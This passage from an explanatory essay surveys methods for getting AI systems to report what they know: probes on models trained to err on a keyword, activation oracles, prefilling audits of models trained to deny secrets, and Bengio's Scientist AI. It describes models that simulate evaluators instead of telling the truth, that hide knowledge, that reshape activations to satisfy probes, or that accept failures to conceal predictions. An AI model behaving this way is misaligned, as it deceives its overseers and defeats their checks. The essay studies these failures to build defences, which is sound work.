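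Better checks still don't provide a guarantee. The person who visits the site becomes the evaluator, and the theorem applies again if she would be wrong in even one situation outside training. A system that learned to simulate her would be more useful than one that simulated the webcam's viewer, but it would still give wrong answers in the situations where she would be wrong.

### Probes on deliberately unreliable models

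The impossibility theorem covers training that uses only an agent's behaviour. Developers can also examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict, for example, whether a statement is true.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues built models to test whether probes can find an answer that a model doesn't give. According to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeats the experiments on recurrent networks, Mallen's team fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained linear probes on prompts without "Bob", then applied them to prompts with it. The probes could recover the correct answer from the activations even when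 the model's output was wrong.

In the probe's training data, the correct answer and the model's own answer were the same, so the probe could have learned to predict either, much as an agent can learn to tell the truth or to match its evaluator. The probe learned to predict the correct answer, which is some evidence that a simple probe can generalise as desired when the training data allow both possibilities.

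The test leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because the researchers knew the correct answers even for the "Bob" prompts. A probe that tracked the researchers' judgments instead of the truth would also have passed. The models were also artificial, because they learned to give wrong answers after a keyword, perhaps while still computing the right answers internally. A system that had learned from the start to predict its evaluators' judgments might represent the truth differently, or not represent it separately at all.

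More recent methods replace the simple formula with another language model. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary words. The oracles could recover information that fine-tuning had put into a model, even though they had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. An oracle can answer questions nobody anticipated, whereas a probe answers only one. But the oracle also learns from questions with known answers, and on other questions it could report what its trainers would find plausible instead of what the activations represent.

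Using probes or oracles in training would take a method outside the theorem's premise about behaviour, but it would also give the system an incentive to satisfy them. If developers rewarded a system whenever a probe agreed with its answers, training could change the activations until the probe gave the desired readings. Keeping some probes only for testing is safer, although developers who repeatedly discard models that fail those tests would still be selecting for models that pass.

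### Getting models to reveal secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared methods that examine activations with methods that use only inputs and outputs. They trained three families of language models to use particular knowledge but deny having it. One model, for example, tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. A separate language model acted as an auditor, using each method to try to guess the secret.

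The methods that did best in all the settings used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. They did not involve looking inside the model. Training a model to deny its knowledge when asked directly had evidently not removed that knowledge from other kinds of reply.

This result is encouraging for cases in which a model has learned to hide something it could easily put into words. It is less relevant to an evaluation simulator, which might continue a prefilled reply with whatever an evaluator would find convincing. The researchers had also planted each secret themselves, so they could tell when the auditor was right. An auditor without that knowledge would need another way to tell whether a confession was true.

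### Recovering a model from choices

A system's actions can also reveal what it predicts. In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They show how to recover that model from the agent's choices, without asking it for probabilities.

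Suppose pressing a button opens a valve with probability 0.7, and an agent will press it 100 times. Before it starts, the agent chooses whether its goal is for the valve to open at most r times or more than r times. A capable agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, which is "more than r" when r is 69 or less and "at most r" when r is 70 or more. The questioner learns that the probability is about 0.7 by finding the r at which the agent switches.

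The incentive resembles that of a scoring rule, because the agent lowers its chance of success if it chooses the goal it thinks is less likely. The method also requires an agent that pursues the goals it receives. An agent that wanted to hide its prediction could choose the less likely goal and accept more failures.

The proof assumes that the agent fully observes the state of its environment, so it doesn't solve the problem of latent variables. If two models of the world give the same probability of success to every course of action, an agent will make the same choices with either, so its choices can't reveal which model it has.

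### Separating claims from facts

The Scientist AI project, led by Yoshua Bengio, proposes changing both the training data and the training target. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) describes the aim as a highly intelligent system with limited means of acting and little tendency to pursue goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the system's honesty and safety.

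The design first separates facts from claims in the training data. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a statement made by a particular source at a particular time. If a flat-earth website states that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the data include only the fact that the website made this claim, and whether the claim is true becomes a latent variable.

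A component called the Explainer then proposes latent statements that might account for each record, and the main network, the Predictor, assigns probabilities to those statements. When someone has asserted x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the possible explanations. Training therefore trains the Predictor to assign probabilities to x being true as well as to people saying x. Developers can later ask whether x is true rather than what a person would say about it.

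The required training objective is zero if every answer equals the Bayesian posterior, and positive otherwise. The posterior is the probability obtained by updating a prior over causal models, such as one that favours models with short descriptions, on the training data. It plays the same role as a forecaster's belief under a strictly proper scoring rule.

This gives the system a definite target even for variables that nobody observes. The statement "the posterior probability that the valve is open is below 0.3" is either true or false once the prior and data are fixed. In principle a computer could check it without anyone seeing the valve.

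The prior must then settle whatever the data can't. In the sealed-tank example, the readings can't show whether the sensor always matches the valve or always reverses it. Suppose the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description, and "reverses" takes three more bits than "matches". If these are the only hypotheses, "matches" has a posterior probability of 8/9, and more readings won't change this. After the sensor reads "open", the honest answer is an 89% chance that the valve is open. Someone with a different prior could honestly give a very different answer.

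### Whether this avoids the impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as the Scientist AI. But a training method with the required objective would distinguish between an honest reporter and an evaluation simulator. If the two answered any question differently, even one that no person could check, at most one of them could have a loss of zero.

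The difficulty is constructing such an objective and training a network to minimise it. Bengio and colleagues specify the properties the objective needs, but don't give a complete training procedure. Calculating the posterior exactly is generally infeasible. To argue that the Predictor is accurate, they assume that, with enough training, its answers approach the posterior on almost all the questions people ask after deployment. For questions whose answers people can't check, this is close to assuming that honesty generalises.

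Given this assumption, they prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare. For example, they count a failure if the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior gives it less than 0.90. Each failure requires the two probabilities to differ by more than 0.05, so if such differences become rare as training continues, failures must too. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio presents the aim as a system that may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The guarantee still allows some confident errors, and it compares the Predictor with the posterior rather than the truth.

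The argument also assumes that the system interprets "x is true" as people do. The system could instead learn to interpret it as "a well-informed person would say x", which would make the system another kind of evaluation simulator. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system will learn the intended meaning because it compresses the data better. For example, the fact that a chemical compound has a certain property can explain measurements, papers and conversations in many languages. A hidden, distorted meaning would need extra complexity to fit them all.

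The compression argument is plausible when direct measurements sometimes contradict what people say. When people's claims are the only evidence, both meanings may explain the data equally well, and a widely shared mistake can look like a fact. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that language models reproduce common human falsehoods, as the TruthfulQA benchmark showed, and that this is consistent with an objective that has no built-in preference for truth. These falsehoods are a warning about the compression argument, but they don't test the Scientist AI design, because ordinary language models learn from text without separating facts from claims as the Scientist AI does.

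Bengio and colleagues acknowledge they have only partly solved the problem of latent knowledge. The Explainer makes the system state some of its reasons in words, and the Predictor must give those reasons probabilities that fit its conclusion. But the network might contain beliefs that no statement in its language expresses.

### The safety bound

The Scientist AI's training must also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. The system would learn from a fixed dataset and treat each published forecast as an outside intervention whose effects it has to predict. Separate software would then look for a forecast that remains correct after publication, such as 0.6 in the concert example. If there were several, as in the bank example, the software would choose between them using explicit criteria, such as a lower risk of harm.

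The same software would block a forecast or an action if the Predictor estimated that it would raise the risk of a specified harm by too much. A dangerous Predictor is one that would still allow too much risk, as judged by the Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues prove that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by loss. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a group. The proof adds up the bound over the groups, so the result is only as reassuring as the values of C and R. According to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

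The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a chatbot harms 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This number is only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

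Independence is unlikely, because one misunderstanding can cause thousands of errors. If one Predictor in a thousand had a single flaw that led it to approve all 10,000 messages, the share would be at least 0.001. An evaluation simulator, for example, would approve every harmful action whose harm the evaluator would miss, without any plan to coordinate its answers. The paper's appendix notes a similar problem, that its estimate of rarity can fail if dangerous errors lie in directions that training hardly penalises.

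The bound also excludes hazards to which the posterior assigns little probability. If the training data gave no reason to suspect that an action was harmful, a Predictor that approved it would not count as dangerous.

All these results are theoretical, and Bengio and colleagues leave tests of the main assumptions to future work. They suggest asking a trained system both whether x is true and whether a given source would say x, and checking that its answers differ where they should. They also suggest testing whether translating or rephrasing a question changes the system's answers. The proposed Predictor would not start from an existing language model, but they note that fine-tuning one with the new data and objective could provide early evidence. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the Scientist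 AI, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.
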